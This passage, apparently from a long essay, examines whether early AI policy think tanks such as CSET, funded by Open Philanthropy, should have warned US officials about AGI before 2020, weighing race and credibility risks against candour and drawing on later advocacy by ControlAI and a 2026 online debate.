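Research, training and advice do look safer to fund than a campaign. A research paper that turns out to be wrong mostly wastes money, and a trained person can change their mind, whereas a bad law may last for decades. But advice can also do harm, since a well-informed government might become better at racing to build AI. Muehlhauser acknowledged that there was usually some doubt about whether even the work he thought had helped did more good than harm.

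The argument is also only a reason not to recommend policies. An adviser could still have told officials that AGI might arrive within 20 years and that nobody yet knew what to do about it. Leaving that out needs another justification, such as the danger of a race or of looking foolish.

### Advice for people going into policy

People planning careers in AI policy received similar advice. In 2017, *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, which Miles Brundage, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote with 80,000 Hours, recommended research over advocacy for the time being because there were few good proposals to advocate. Brundage thought that policy for human-level or superintelligent AI probably mattered more in the long run than policy for driverless cars or drones, but that for many people short-term work would be a necessary or useful step towards the "skills and credibility"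 that the larger questions required.

In *Working in US AI policy* (2019), 80,000 Hours advised Americans to build expertise before trying to change much. According to its summary at the time, there was room for hundreds of people in roles that "may one day allow them" to work on the most relevant parts of AI policy. The 2023 revision dropped "one day". The people thanked in the notes to the 2019 article include Muehlhauser and five people who worked at CSET at some point, among them Toner and Carrick Flynn, so largely the same circle was giving the advice, funding the work and doing it.

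The original guide already had a section called "Be careful to avoid doing harm". In the 2023 text of that section, 80,000 Hours says thoughtfulness and honesty are among the most reliable ways to avoid harm, and warns that "scheming of any sort can be harmful". Someone following this advice could avoid bringing up AGI in a meeting about chips, but could not lie about their views if an official asked.

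### Premature regulation

Open Philanthropy had worried about AI regulation for nearly three years when it funded CSET. In May 2016, Karnofsky wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that regulating AI at that point would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive. It could slow the development of systems that did a lot of good and posed few risks, or drive research underground or abroad. He also worried that if he funded people to think about the misuse of AI, they would want as much attention as possible for their subject, which would make bad rules more likely.

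In 2016 it was plausible that regulation would do more harm than good, because the dangerous systems did not exist yet and lawmakers would have struggled to define them. It is less clear that silence was the right response. Karnofsky thought AI risk had received so much attention, some of it exaggerated, that premature regulation was "already a live risk". He concluded that there should be more credible public analysis of whether and when governments should step in, even if the analysts only argued against intervention for the foreseeable future.

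The word "premature" also implies that a right time will come. By 2025, Berger and Oehlsen were writing for Open Philanthropy, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, that governments had many policy levers they "can and should use right now". They considered California's SB 53, which requires safety practices of large AI developers, a valuable proposal. But they kept some of the earlier caution, and still thought that rules aimed at smaller harms were often too restrictive.

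### Starting a race

As an example of accidental harm, Brundage suggested that people in AI policy might make an arms race more likely by promoting the idea that machine intelligence gives a country a strategic advantage over its rivals "without sufficiently discussing the importance of cooperation". This is an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense, and probably the best reason for discretion about AGI in particular. A better system for sorting satellite photographs is useful, but a defence ministry can accept a rival getting one first. It might not accept a rival being first to build a machine that could do the work of every scientist in the country.

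The hazard matters only if a race is dangerous in itself. In an April 2019 commentary for *Foreign Affairs*, CNAS argued that the perception of a race would "prompt everyone to rush to deploy unsafe AI systems", and that falling behind was not the real danger for any country. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) makes a similar case, arguing that there is no AI arms race but that believing in one could lead competitors to cut corners on testing. On the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Toner also argued that talk of an arms race was premature. These arguments are about incentives, mostly concerning military AI, and they don't measure what officials do after they hear about AGI. But they are sensible, and Cold War history gives them some support.

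It's less clear that officials still had to learn the idea of an AI race. AI and robotics researchers had warned of a "global AI arms race" in autonomous weapons in a 2015 open letter, and the Pentagon had an AI strategy by the time of the CNAS commentary. One more warning might have added little to a race that officials already believed in, or it might have added a lot, since people who already think they are racing are the most likely to treat AGI as the goal.

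Near-term framing doesn't remove the hazard either. A paper on which country has more AI researchers also presents AI as a source of national advantage, and critics later asked whether CSET's work on China worsened the rivalry it was supposed to calm. Brundage warned against discussing advantage without also discussing cooperation, and a think tank can make that mistake even if it never mentions AGI.

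### Credibility

Brundage also warned that people could discredit the field through low-quality analysis, or by framing the problem "in a non-credible or sensationalist way". According to 80,000 Hours, anyone associated with a small community such as effective altruism could harm the prospects of other members who wanted to work with government. It suggested that readers who would not wear a suit every day might prefer another career. People in Washington often have to make snap judgments about strangers, so they rely heavily on credentials and conventional behaviour. An unknown analyst who opened with human extinction was therefore taking a risk.

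Writers worried about unsafe AI took care to distance themselves from science fiction. In its *Foreign Affairs* commentary, CNAS assured readers there was "no need to fear a robot uprising". This may have been a sincere judgement rather than a tactic, but it shows how one could warn about AI in Washington in 2019 and remain respectable.

Other evidence suggests that the taboo was weaker than people assumed. In 2016, Open Philanthropy asked 35 AI researchers, including likely critics, to discuss its plans, and had 25 conversations. Karnofsky reported fewer strong sceptics than he had expected. Most of the researchers had not thought much about the risks, but seemed generally supportive. The sample probably understated scepticism, since a few prominent researchers whom he suspected of being highly sceptical declined to talk. The conversations were also with scientists rather than officials,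 so they don't show whether officials would have listened.

Danzig is a more telling case because he showed that someone with the right background could put frightening language in front of the military. The subtitle of *Technology Roulette* contains the phrase "loss of control", and he told the military that the "national security establishment will lose control of what it creates". He meant something broader than people being unable to stop a superhuman system, since he included accidents, sabotage and biotechnology. Fewer people could have spoken to the military this way about AGI, but CSET was led by a former head of IARPA, and its credibility was one of the things Open Philanthropy was paying for.

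### Speaking later

Waiting has a clear advantage because an adviser can always speak later but can't take back what they've already said. In 2017 Brundage expected that implementing long-term AI policy, as opposed to researching it, would probably not become especially critical for years. In the meantime people could learn more and get into better positions.

Muehlhauser opened his 2020 post with a story that he used only to show how much technology policy can achieve, but it also shows the value of being ready. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, two American foundations funded a task force on nuclear proliferation. Ash Carter and other experts wrote a report on the Soviet arsenal and briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who built a consensus among their colleagues within about a month. By 2013 the resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

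The foundations had experts ready when the senators needed them, which supports the case for investing in people first. But the experts spoke openly about the danger. Carter and his colleagues warned that if even one Soviet weapon in ten thousand fell into the wrong hands, it could cause the worst destruction since Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Nobody doubted that the weapons existed, which gave them an advantage.

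Waiting helps only if people learn something in the meantime, and they seem to have learned slowly. Two years after Muehlhauser's post, Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which Open Philanthropy commissioned, still described limited strategic clarity as a key bottleneck. Researchers had written to 229 people with knowledge of the field in late 2022 and received 107 responses.

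The opportunity may also disappear. Brundage called for urgent answers to policy questions because solutions could take a long time to implement, people's interests would harden, and AI might advance suddenly. 80,000 Hours thought that some of the most valuable work was spotting policy traps early, because once they are obvious it is often too late. Its more recent *AI policy in the US government* lists being in position when a policy window opens as one advantage of working inside government, since the window may close quickly.

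### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An adviser is deciding whether to tell a group of officials about AGI. The warning has a 30% chance (p) of leading to helpful action worth 100 units, and a 10% chance (q) of starting a harmful race that costs 200 units. Otherwise nothing happens. The expected value of speaking is:

p × 100 − q × 200 = 30 − 20 = 10

Speaking is better than permanent silence, which is worth zero. In general, this holds when the chance of helpful action divided by the chance of a race is greater than the harm divided by the benefit. Here the harm is twice the benefit, so helpful action has to be more than twice as likely as a race. If the chance of a race were 20%, speaking would be worth −10 and the adviser should keep quiet.

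If the adviser waits a few years, AGI may arrive first or governments may commit themselves to a course, making the warning worthless. But the adviser may also learn to recognise half of the situations in which a warning would start a race, and keep quiet in those. This would cut the expected harm from 20 to 10, so the option to speak later is worth 20 if there is still time.

| Chance that there is still time | Speak now | Wait and learn nothing | Wait and learn to avoid half the races |
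|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 8 | 16 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 40% | 10 | 4 | 8 |

If an adviser learns nothing by waiting, waiting is always worse than speaking now. If the adviser does learn something, waiting is better as long as the advice has more than a 50% chance of still coming in time. That chance falls if AGI comes sooner, and at 40% the adviser should speak now.

Short timelines don't always favour speaking, though. With q at 20%, a warning now is worth −10 however soon AGI arrives. Waiting and learning would be worth 10 if there were still time, so it would be better than speaking now even with a tiny chance of being in time. Speaking now could be the better choice only if AGI's approach made officials more likely to respond well or less likely to race.

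The calculation can also include credibility. Under the original numbers, there is a 60% chance that officials ignore the warning. If they then also think less of the adviser, a loss of 10 units, the value of speaking now falls to 4. But if the adviser also talked about cooperation, as Brundage recommended, and this halved the chance of a race, speaking now would be worth 20 units before any loss of credibility. The adviser therefore has options besides a blunt warning and silence.

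### The forecast and its later reception

How long an adviser could wait to speak depended on when advanced AI would arrive. In 2016, Karnofsky forecast at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. If the chance was exactly 10%, an adviser who waited the full 20 years would still have a 90% chance of speaking before transformative AI arrived, and in the worked example that adviser should wait. But 10% was a minimum, and Karnofsky considered even 20 years "urgent" for a philanthropist because institutions take so long to build.

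In 2025, Berger and Oehlsen wrote that the forecast had "felt very bold at the time", but that some of Open Philanthropy's early views, including this one, now seemed "accurate or even conservative in retrospect". This suggests that the staff would have given a higher number by then, although 2036 was still 11 years away and it was too early to judge whether the forecast had come true. Berger and Oehlsen also cited the forecasting site Metaculus, where users' median date for AGI was June 2033. AGI and transformative AI are not quite the same thing, but on that estimate an adviser who waited until mid-2033 would have a 50% chance of speaking before AGI arrived, which is the break-even point in the example. The real deadline would be earlier, because governments need time to act on a warning.

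The careers advice has changed too. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy* is now a guide to the kind of work that Brundage advised most people to put off in 2017. The organisation considers advocacy aimed at policymakers particularly important, though it still warns that advocates who do the job poorly can harm their own cause.

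## The case for telling officials, and whether they would have listened

Officials who follow advice without knowing the reason for it may drop it when circumstances change. In 2021, CSET's Arnold and Toner asked the government to build a national testbed for AI, arguing that AI systems were fragile. If the government had built it and the systems had then become more reliable, officials would have had good grounds to cut the testbed's budget. Someone worried about loss of control would have wanted to increase it, because on that view more capable systems are more dangerous. Officials who had never heard of that worry couldn't have used it to argue for a larger budget.

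People also need time to get used to a strange idea. The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found that ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the most effective persuasion methods measured, shift attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. Officials aren't voters, but few will reorder their priorities after one meeting either. If CSET had begun mentioning AGI when it opened in early 2019, it would have had more than three years to hold such meetings before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

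A think tank that told officials about AGI might also have gained some credibility. Advisers can lose credibility by bringing up AGI, which is the case for discretion, but they also gain it by being right about something that others dismissed. This would have been a gamble, since a think tank that predicted AGI by 2022 would have looked foolish in 2023. A more modest claim would have been much safer, for example that well-funded companies were trying to build AGI and that some experts thought it possible within 20 years.

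Telling officials would also have let them decide for themselves how seriously to take AGI. Muehlhauser, who investigated the CSET grant, later wrote that his own view since 2010 had been that if anyone built superintelligence in anything like current conditions, everyone would probably die or lose nearly all their power. When he gave weight to other people's views, he became more agnostic and did not consistently think this outcome more likely than not. Officials might still have wanted to know that someone who helped fund their advisers thought human extinction a serious possibility, even if they then dismissed the idea.

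A think tank could easily have told officials that there was a larger worry without asking them to do anything about it. *AI Accidents* could have included a short notice like the one about human-level AI in the 2018 report on malicious use.

### The April 2026 exchange

In April 2026, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that now campaigns for a pause in AI development, argued more broadly for speaking plainly. He wrote on X that effective altruists had brought bad habits into work on AI risk, such as being "extremely strategic and game-playing" about how they presented their views. He also accused some of them of playing down their concerns to avoid looking alarmist. He thought they hoped to build influence to use later, but that speaking out in the present would always seem too risky to them.

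Bensinger worried mainly about public understanding. In his view, "society depends on people blurting out their views pretty regularly", or at least on their having simple aims, such as making money or getting Democrats elected. Listeners can allow for aims like these, but not easily for an expert's complicated reasons for leaving things out.

Washington in 2019 shows how this could work, though Bensinger did not use it as an example. If every AI specialist an official meets talks only about chips and talent, the official will reasonably conclude that specialists don't worry about AGI. Officials can be misled this way even if nobody tells them anything false. Anyone who then mentions AGI looks like a crank, which gives the next specialist another reason to keep quiet.

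Bensinger also claimed that ordinary scientists would have been more inclined than the effective altruists to state their concerns, because scientists are often bad at political games and know it. Evidence from around 2016 counts somewhat against this claim, since AI researchers were more willing to predict human-level machines in a survey than to discuss them with one another.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, replied that he had not seen effective altruists lie or equivocate much, or be particularly shy about their beliefs. Karnofsky had publicly put the chance of disaster at 50%, and had said that if everyone thought as he did, the world would probably pause AI development. Alexander thought the dispute was really about Open Philanthropy "being pretty careful how they phrase things for public consumption", and defended that caution.

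He also turned the charge against MIRI, which he blamed for introducing DeepMind to its funders and for spreading excitement about superintelligence in Silicon Valley. MIRI had also warned that superintelligence would destroy the world, but Alexander thought investors had paid less attention to that warning. If he was right, this was an attention hazard, and it is probably the best historical argument for discretion. But it concerns investors who hoped to get rich, and officials have different incentives. By 2019, DeepMind and OpenAI already existed, so a think tank could no longer prevent their founding by keeping quiet.

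Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then wrote a long comment disputing both posts. He thought Bensinger knew few of the people at Open Philanthropy and had confused their views with those of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Shlegeris said he had never felt pressure from Open Philanthropy's people to play down his concerns, and he saw nothing wrong with MIRI saying openly that the risk was high. He thought the main argument against giving MIRI more influence was that some of its beliefs about the risk were mistaken, which led it to argue unpersuasively and recommend the wrong things. He agreed that some effective altruists equivocated or were shy about their beliefs, but thought Open Philanthropy's AI staff did this less than many others.

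Shlegeris thought Alexander's attack on MIRI was unfair. Alexander had suggested that Amodei's writing on AI risk sometimes read oddly because he was trying to reach people whom MIRI had driven away. Shlegeris replied that Amodei's core audience had never heard of MIRI. He thought Amodei's main difficulty was that many people find an AI catastrophe within a few years implausible. If officials in 2019 also found it implausible, tactful phrasing would not have changed their minds, and only better arguments or evidence could have helped.

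Bensinger apologised for blurring different people together and accepted that many past and present staff at Open Philanthropy had reasonable views. He still thought his criticism of the wider culture was largely right, but was unsure how to divide the blame between Open Philanthropy, the Oxford researchers and MIRI. Others kept arguing about whether one former Open Philanthropy researcher had ever recommended playing down the risks. Two of them asked ChatGPT to search her writings and disagreed about whether it had found anything.

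None of them was discussing what think tanks told officials before 2020. Alexander's evidence shows that Karnofsky spoke frankly on a blog and in conversation. Bensinger's complaint could still be right, because a funder can be candid with its own readers while the analysts it funds say nothing about AGI in a briefing.

### Allegations about the funder

A commenter in another online discussion had a different impression of Open Philanthropy from Shlegeris's, alleging that its staff had tried to "block or restrain multiple efforts" by people who wanted to explain AI risks to policymakers plainly. The commenter was fairly comfortable with political tact and granted that Open Philanthropy had a real dilemma, because many people who understood the arguments about AGI had no policy experience, and many people with policy experience had not engaged with the arguments. The commenter expected the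 staff to say that the people making these efforts were the wrong messengers and that the potential harm was too great. The commenter also said that the blocking had become less severe over time and that some of it may have prevented harm.

The commenter did not name any of these efforts or say when they took place, so outsiders can't check the allegation, and it may not concern the years before 2020.

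Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2024), answered a range of complaints in *lukeprog's Quick takes* in November 2024. He wrote that Open Philanthropy turned down most of the opportunities it saw, and that most of the guesses he had heard about its reasons were wrong. He said staff often declined to fund work they considered good because another funder was a better fit. They spent almost no time advocating specific policies themselves, and they funded people who disagreed with them, including some who doubted that AI posed any catastrophic risk. He added that frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, were "creating enormous risks to humanity", and that his grantees criticised them too rarely.

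When some readers doubted that grantees criticised the companies much, he posted a list of examples a colleague had collected. He later withdrew the entries for two journalists because Open Philanthropy had never funded their publication.

In another post, Muehlhauser encouraged people who believe that superintelligence would kill everyone to make that case "loudly and repeatedly", and called the lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing the risk. But he thought most concrete progress had come from dozens of people working for years behind the scenes. These posts strongly suggest that by then he did not oppose plain speaking on principle. They do not address the charge that staff had discouraged particular people from approaching policymakers.

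A funder can also shape a field without blocking anyone. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, estimated in 2025 that American AI governance had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. Open Philanthropy's public preference for research and training in 2020 would help explain this imbalance, even if the allegation is false.

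### Informing and persuading

Gabriel Alfour designed the lobbying strategy of ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (February 2026), he argued that think tanks had misunderstood their problem. He described lobbying as four steps: get people's attention, inform them, persuade them to care, and help them to act. He wrote that most AI policy organisations act as if persuasion were the hard part, and so they worry about respectability and the "Overton window", the range of ideas considered acceptable in politics.

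In Alfour's experience, persuasion is the easiest step, because lawmakers want to stay alive like everyone else. But most of the lawmakers ControlAI meets have not heard of AGI, superintelligence or the risk of extinction. Before the campaign began, experts warned ControlAI that politicians could not hear about such things, and some recommended talking about "current issues" instead.

The "Spectre" of the title is Alfour's name for the AI safety community's tendency to find respectable alternatives to telling people about extinction. He doesn't think anyone planned this. Each alternative is defensible, and a policy researcher who chooses one feels professional and sophisticated. But he thinks that, as a result, the public and its leaders are hearing about the danger ten years too late. If he is right, the early think tanks deserve some of the blame, since they began briefing officials in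 those years.

ControlAI had used near-term framing too. According to Alfour, it began with short campaigns, including one on deepfakes (realistic fake images and recordings), partly to get funding. The forum administrator Oliver Habryka called the deepfake campaign misleading and guessed that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour denied misleading people and asked for the arguments behind the charge. Whoever is right, a group that uses near-term framing can also lose credibility if people suspect that it cares little about the problem it campaigns on.

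The habit has also continued after some of the reasons for it disappeared. The head of a French think tank reported in 2026 that about ten civil society groups, most of which had called for international limits on AI, had drafted a joint submission to an international consultation that named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks. The groups wanted to start a conversation with officials and feared that officials who disagreed with the choice of risk would stop reading. The think tank spent two weeks considering whether to sign, then sent its own submission that named the risks.

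Alfour's distinction between informing and persuading is harder to maintain when the action is costly. One commenter on his essay argued that information may be enough to get a politician to sign a vague statement, but a law that stops companies from making a lot of money requires the politician to accept the underlying worldview. Another pointed out that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, had been out for months and that many important people seemed to have read it. This commenter would have expected things to look very different if persuasion were easy.

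### What officials had already heard

Some very senior officials had heard about AGI well before CSET opened. In October 2016, Barack Obama's advisers discussed "General AI" in a White House report on AI policy that cited papers from MIRI and from Bostrom's institute at Oxford. They described the fear that machines might improve themselves until people could no longer understand or control them, with human extinction as the worst outcome. But they agreed with what they described as a consensus among private-sector experts that general AI would "not be achieved for at least decades", and concluded that long-term concerns should have little effect on current policy.

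They reasoned that the government should follow almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. The best way to prepare for speculative risks, they wrote, was to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems already visible, while investing in research on longer-term capabilities. CSET later did much the same. An analyst there who wanted to present long-run worries as near-term problems could have claimed White House support for doing so.

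But a worried think tank could also have disputed the advisers' claim. Someone who expects AGI may want the government to track the largest developers' progress, ask them what they are trying to build, and plan for a system that nobody can switch off. These measures make much less sense to someone who thinks general AI is many decades away. CSET employed several people who had helped with Dafoe's Oxford agenda, so it was well placed to explain the difference.

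Obama discussed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with *WIRED* in 2016. He had evidently thought about the subject, but said he had told his national security team not to worry much yet about machines taking over the world, and to worry instead about hostile people breaking into computer systems.

The Defense Department received a harsher judgement in a 2017 report from JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. JASON wrote that most computer scientists considered the claims of existential threats from AI "at best uninformed". The group saw no sign of a revolution in AGI to match the one in narrower systems, and thought AGI research got more attention than its size and success justified. A Pentagon official who had read this and then heard a CSET analyst warn about AGI would probably have trusted JASON.

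Other people were more receptive. In 2017, Elon Musk warned a meeting of US governors about the existential risk from AI. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report* for that year suggested that it might be prudent, or "even morally obligatory", to consider how an AGI could improve itself into a superintelligence. Hillary Clinton wrote in her memoir that she had come home more alarmed from each campaign trip to Silicon Valley. She wrote that her staff "lived in fear" that she would start talking about the rise of the robots at a town hall in Iowa, and that maybe she should have.

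Clinton's story supports both sides. She was a former Secretary of State who took the danger seriously without any help from a think tank, so at least one leading American politician was sympathetic. But her staff thought mentioning it in public would make her look ridiculous.

British officials went further, though later. In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, the UK government wrote that it took the long-term risk of non-aligned AGI seriously. Dominic Cummings, who had advised Prime Minister Boris Johnson, had followed the debate about AGI for years, and in 2021 Johnson quoted the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord in a speech that touched on existential risk. A United Nations report that year also mentioned existential risk and recommended regulating AI to align it with shared global values.

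A few well-connected people may have been behind many of these passages. A member of the AI safety community who collected such statements in 2023 thought they knew who was responsible for a fair number of them. They took this as evidence of what their network could achieve, and were less convinced that many officials were worried. They also wrote that many people in the community, including at MIRI, which is now more outspoken with politicians, had consciously tried for years to keep AI risk from becoming a prominent political issue.

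The British example is some evidence that openness could work before ChatGPT, since researchers at Oxford and Cambridge had discussed AGI in public for years. It is weaker evidence about Washington in 2019. The Obama administration had left office, and CSET's audience was mostly national security officials, whose scientific advisers had called fears about AGI uninformed. Alfour's picture of people who have never heard of the problem may fit many of these officials. Others had probably heard of it and didn't believe it, so a think tank would have had to persuade them as well as inform them.

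### Recent experience with legislators

ControlAI has the best-documented recent campaign to tell legislators about extinction risk from AI. Its UK staff began in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts. They send cold emails, brief each politician who agrees to meet, and ask them to sign a short statement. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, is the fullest account. Both writers belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, which they declare as a conflict of interest.

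| Country | Staff doing the briefing | Period | Briefed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | About 3 | 16 months to May 2026 | More than 160 meetings | 125 signatories, two House of Lords debates and a proposed amendment to a bill |
| Canada | 1 | About 9 months | 100 lawmakers | Several parliamentary hearings |
| United States | About 1.2 | About 9 months | 18 members of Congress, and staff at more than 90 offices | Too early to compare |

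Of the British politicians who attended a meeting and had not already supported the campaign, about 48.5% signed. That is an impressive rate for a cold approach about human extinction, though politicians who agree to meet are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore the email. Of the 125 signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 47 of the 650 MPs (7%) signed. The other 32 belonged to the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

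An MP briefed on extinction risk could sign the statement without personally believing that AI might kill everyone. Signatories agree that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company heads have called extinction risk a global priority, that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and that the UK should keep its promise to regulate the most powerful AI.

One commenter who criticised Alfour's essay counted only 35 MPs among the 112 signatories that ControlAI had in February 2026, and found that 33 MPs had signed another motion on AI that same month. The commenter also looked up what five randomly chosen MPs from ControlAI's list had said about AI. One had given a speech on the dangers of superintelligence. For the other four, the commenter found either nothing or remarks on matters such as deepfakes and data centres. Alfour replied that his narrower point was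 that the experts who thought politicians could not hear about extinction had been wrong.

lgonza compared the campaign with eight others and ranked it at or near the top for speed. The ranking depends partly on counting peers and members of the devolved legislatures. ControlAI gained about three MPs a month. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, gained 192 MPs in about five and a half years, which is also about three a month, and the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on the European Union, gained about seven. But both of those campaigns began with subjects that every MP already knew about, and ControlAI did not.

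ControlAI has also mostly met backbenchers. In late 2024 and 2025, ministers held at least 530 documented meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The early think tanks mostly wanted to influence people inside the executive branch, where ControlAI has had the least success.

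ControlAI says it has briefed over 100 members of the US Congress and staff since mid-2025. Most of them were staff, judging by lgonza's figures. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) says the group had briefed 279 lawmakers across all countries by March 2026.

By mid-2026, about 40 current members of Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023, according to a tracker from the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. That is about 7% of Congress, close to ControlAI's share of the Commons. The count includes anyone who has publicly raised the subject, so it is weak evidence of how much they care. Only about three members had sponsored legislation on it.

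*What Washington Says About AGI*, from January 2026, used a different method and gave a lower number. One AI model searched for every member's public statements, and another scored how seriously each member took AGI. About 20 members scored highly, and the search found no substantial statements on AI from 151. The author checked the quotations used in the article and some of the scores, but warned that the scores were noisy. A commenter who worked in politics said that members' speeches may not match their beliefs or their votes.

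The list of names is also relevant to the fear of starting a race. Of the 21 members on it, seven talk about AGI only or mainly in terms of beating China. Nancy Mace, a Republican from South Carolina, said that if America fell behind China, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". The other 14 showed at least some concern about safety or other harms, although a few also worried about China. Not all officials who learn about AGI respond by wanting to build it first, but enough do to make the attention hazard a serious worry.

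Some House members took the warning seriously. At a hearing described in Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, Representative Jill Tokuda called artificial superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". She was responding to testimony from Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who works for the AI Policy Network. Representative Dusty Johnson suspected that the hearing had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members".

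The conversation can move quickly to competition, as it did at another gathering, a 2026 roundtable. Representative Eli Crane, a former Navy SEAL, asked whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction". According to the Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, Beall, who was also on this panel, warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress did not deal with key national security concerns. Another speaker did not think AI would kill us.

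### Why this says little about 2019

ControlAI's staff have material that nobody had in 2019. The document Alfour shares most often is a 2023 statement on extinction risk signed by leading academics and the heads of AI companies. An analyst who raised extinction at the Pentagon in 2019 would have had to rely on philosophers, surveys and a few entrepreneurs, and explain why most computer scientists seemed unworried.

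Officials can also now see much more of the danger for themselves. ChatGPT gave ordinary people direct experience of a general-purpose system. More recently, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that concern in Congress about developers losing control of their models has grown after prominent cyber incidents. When Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence in September 2026, he cited the companies' admissions that they were losing control. That same day, OpenAI released a model that its president said might qualify as AGI (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links the bills in both countries to growing fears that powerful systems will escape human control.

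A short calculation shows how much these changes matter. Its numbers are invented. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that officials in 2019 would have listened to a warning about AGI. If they would have, legislators in 2025 would almost certainly listen too, say with 95% probability. But if officials in 2019 would not have listened, ChatGPT and everything after it might still have changed their minds by 2025, say with 80% probability. After seeing that legislators did listen in 2025, the odds that officials would have listened in 2019 are:

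(0.30 ÷ 0.70) × (0.95 ÷ 0.80) ≈ 0.51

Odds of 0.51 are a probability of about 34%, so ControlAI's success should barely change this person's mind. Someone who thinks ChatGPT made less difference might replace the 80% with 40% and end up at about 50%. The recent results are therefore weaker evidence about 2019 the more one attributes them to events since then.

Events alone don't convince every official, though. After Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model that was unusually good at hacking, the same French think tank head found that ministerial advisers became more interested in cyberattacks but did not start worrying about loss of control. Many suspected hype. Some officials in 2026 still needed someone they trusted to explain what the evidence meant, and a think tank could have started building that trust in 2019.

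Better evidence would come from people who raised the subject with American officials before ChatGPT, but there are only a few examples. Danzig warned the military about losing control of its technology in 2018, though he meant something broader than AGI. CSET published a study of general AI in China in July 2022 and does not seem to have lost its audience as a result. But that study was mainly about what a rival might achieve, which is probably the easiest kind of AGI warning for a national security official to accept.

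## Sincere near-term research or a concealed agenda

CSET's early silence about AGI could be explained in two ways. In one account, most of the staff did not expect AGI soon, and they wrote about visas and chips because officials had questions about them. In the other, a funder that feared human extinction paid for research that looked neutral, and officials took it at face value. People on both sides mostly agree about what CSET published, but they disagree about why it did so and how much an official could have known of the funder's reasons.

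### Working from data

The best evidence that CSET's staff were not hiding anything is Toner's statement, in a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, that most of her team was not "AGI-pilled". Schneider had asked about the lack of "AI will arrive in 2027" analysis from CSET, which was already writing about chip export controls in 2020. Toner replied that her colleagues had done a lot of work on scaling (how models improve with more compute and data) and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), but not the "OMG AGI" work.

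Part of her explanation was that there had been a "giant gulf" between the systems researchers could test and hypothetical concerns about future AGI. Over the previous two years the gulf had narrowed enough for researchers to study current systems and extrapolate, which suited CSET's evidence-based approach. She was hiring someone to work on "frontier AI", a term she preferred to AGI. CSET had also held a workshop in July 2025 on whether AI might automate AI research and set off an "intelligence explosion".

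CSET relied on data from the start. In 2019 Toner told Wiblin and Harris that its data scientists would collect research papers, investment records, job postings and CVs. She suspected that the intelligence agencies overlooked these sources because they were public. A recent project of this kind examined about 2,800 AI contracts from the Chinese military. The largest contracts went to state-owned companies, but most went to private firms and universities. Nobody could have compiled such a dataset on AGI in 2019, because no military had contracts for it.

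But CSET could have collected some data on AGI. Hannas and his colleagues later counted Chinese institutes, grants and company plans for general AI. Similar methods would have worked on OpenAI and DeepMind, which published papers, hired people and announced their aims. So although a lack of data explains why CSET made no forecasts of AGI, it is a weaker explanation for why its analysts wrote so little about the companies trying to build AGI.

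In 2019, Wiblin asked Toner whether anyone in Washington or at CSET thought about machine learning systems that could reason generally and learn to act in new areas as people do. She said it was "not something that I consider in my day job", though it was interesting to read about on the weekends. She thought there was "a healthy skepticism" about the idea in Washington. General reasoning was not in CSET's "wheelhouse" because it was concentrating on decisions coming up soon.

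This probably described her job accurately. But a listener who knew nothing else about Toner might have concluded that AGI was a hobby of hers, when she had taken the prospect seriously for years.

### AI as a normal technology

CSET's analysts would have had a stronger reason to leave out AGI if they thought the whole idea was a mistake. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, made a well-known case for that view in an April 2025 essay. They compare AI to electricity and do not deny that AI's effects will be large, but they object that utopians and pessimists both treat it as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *AI as Normal Technology*, 2025).

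In *AI as Normal Technology*, Stephens quotes the outline of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, where they call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They consider accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend), and argue that these risks need very different remedies if AI is a normal technology than if it is humanlike. They want governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, so that society can absorb failures and recover.

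If they are right, near-term policy is the right policy, and Arnold and Toner's proposals for sharing accident reports and building a national testbed look like sensible ways to improve resilience. An analyst who shared this view in 2019 would have had no reason to mention AGI.

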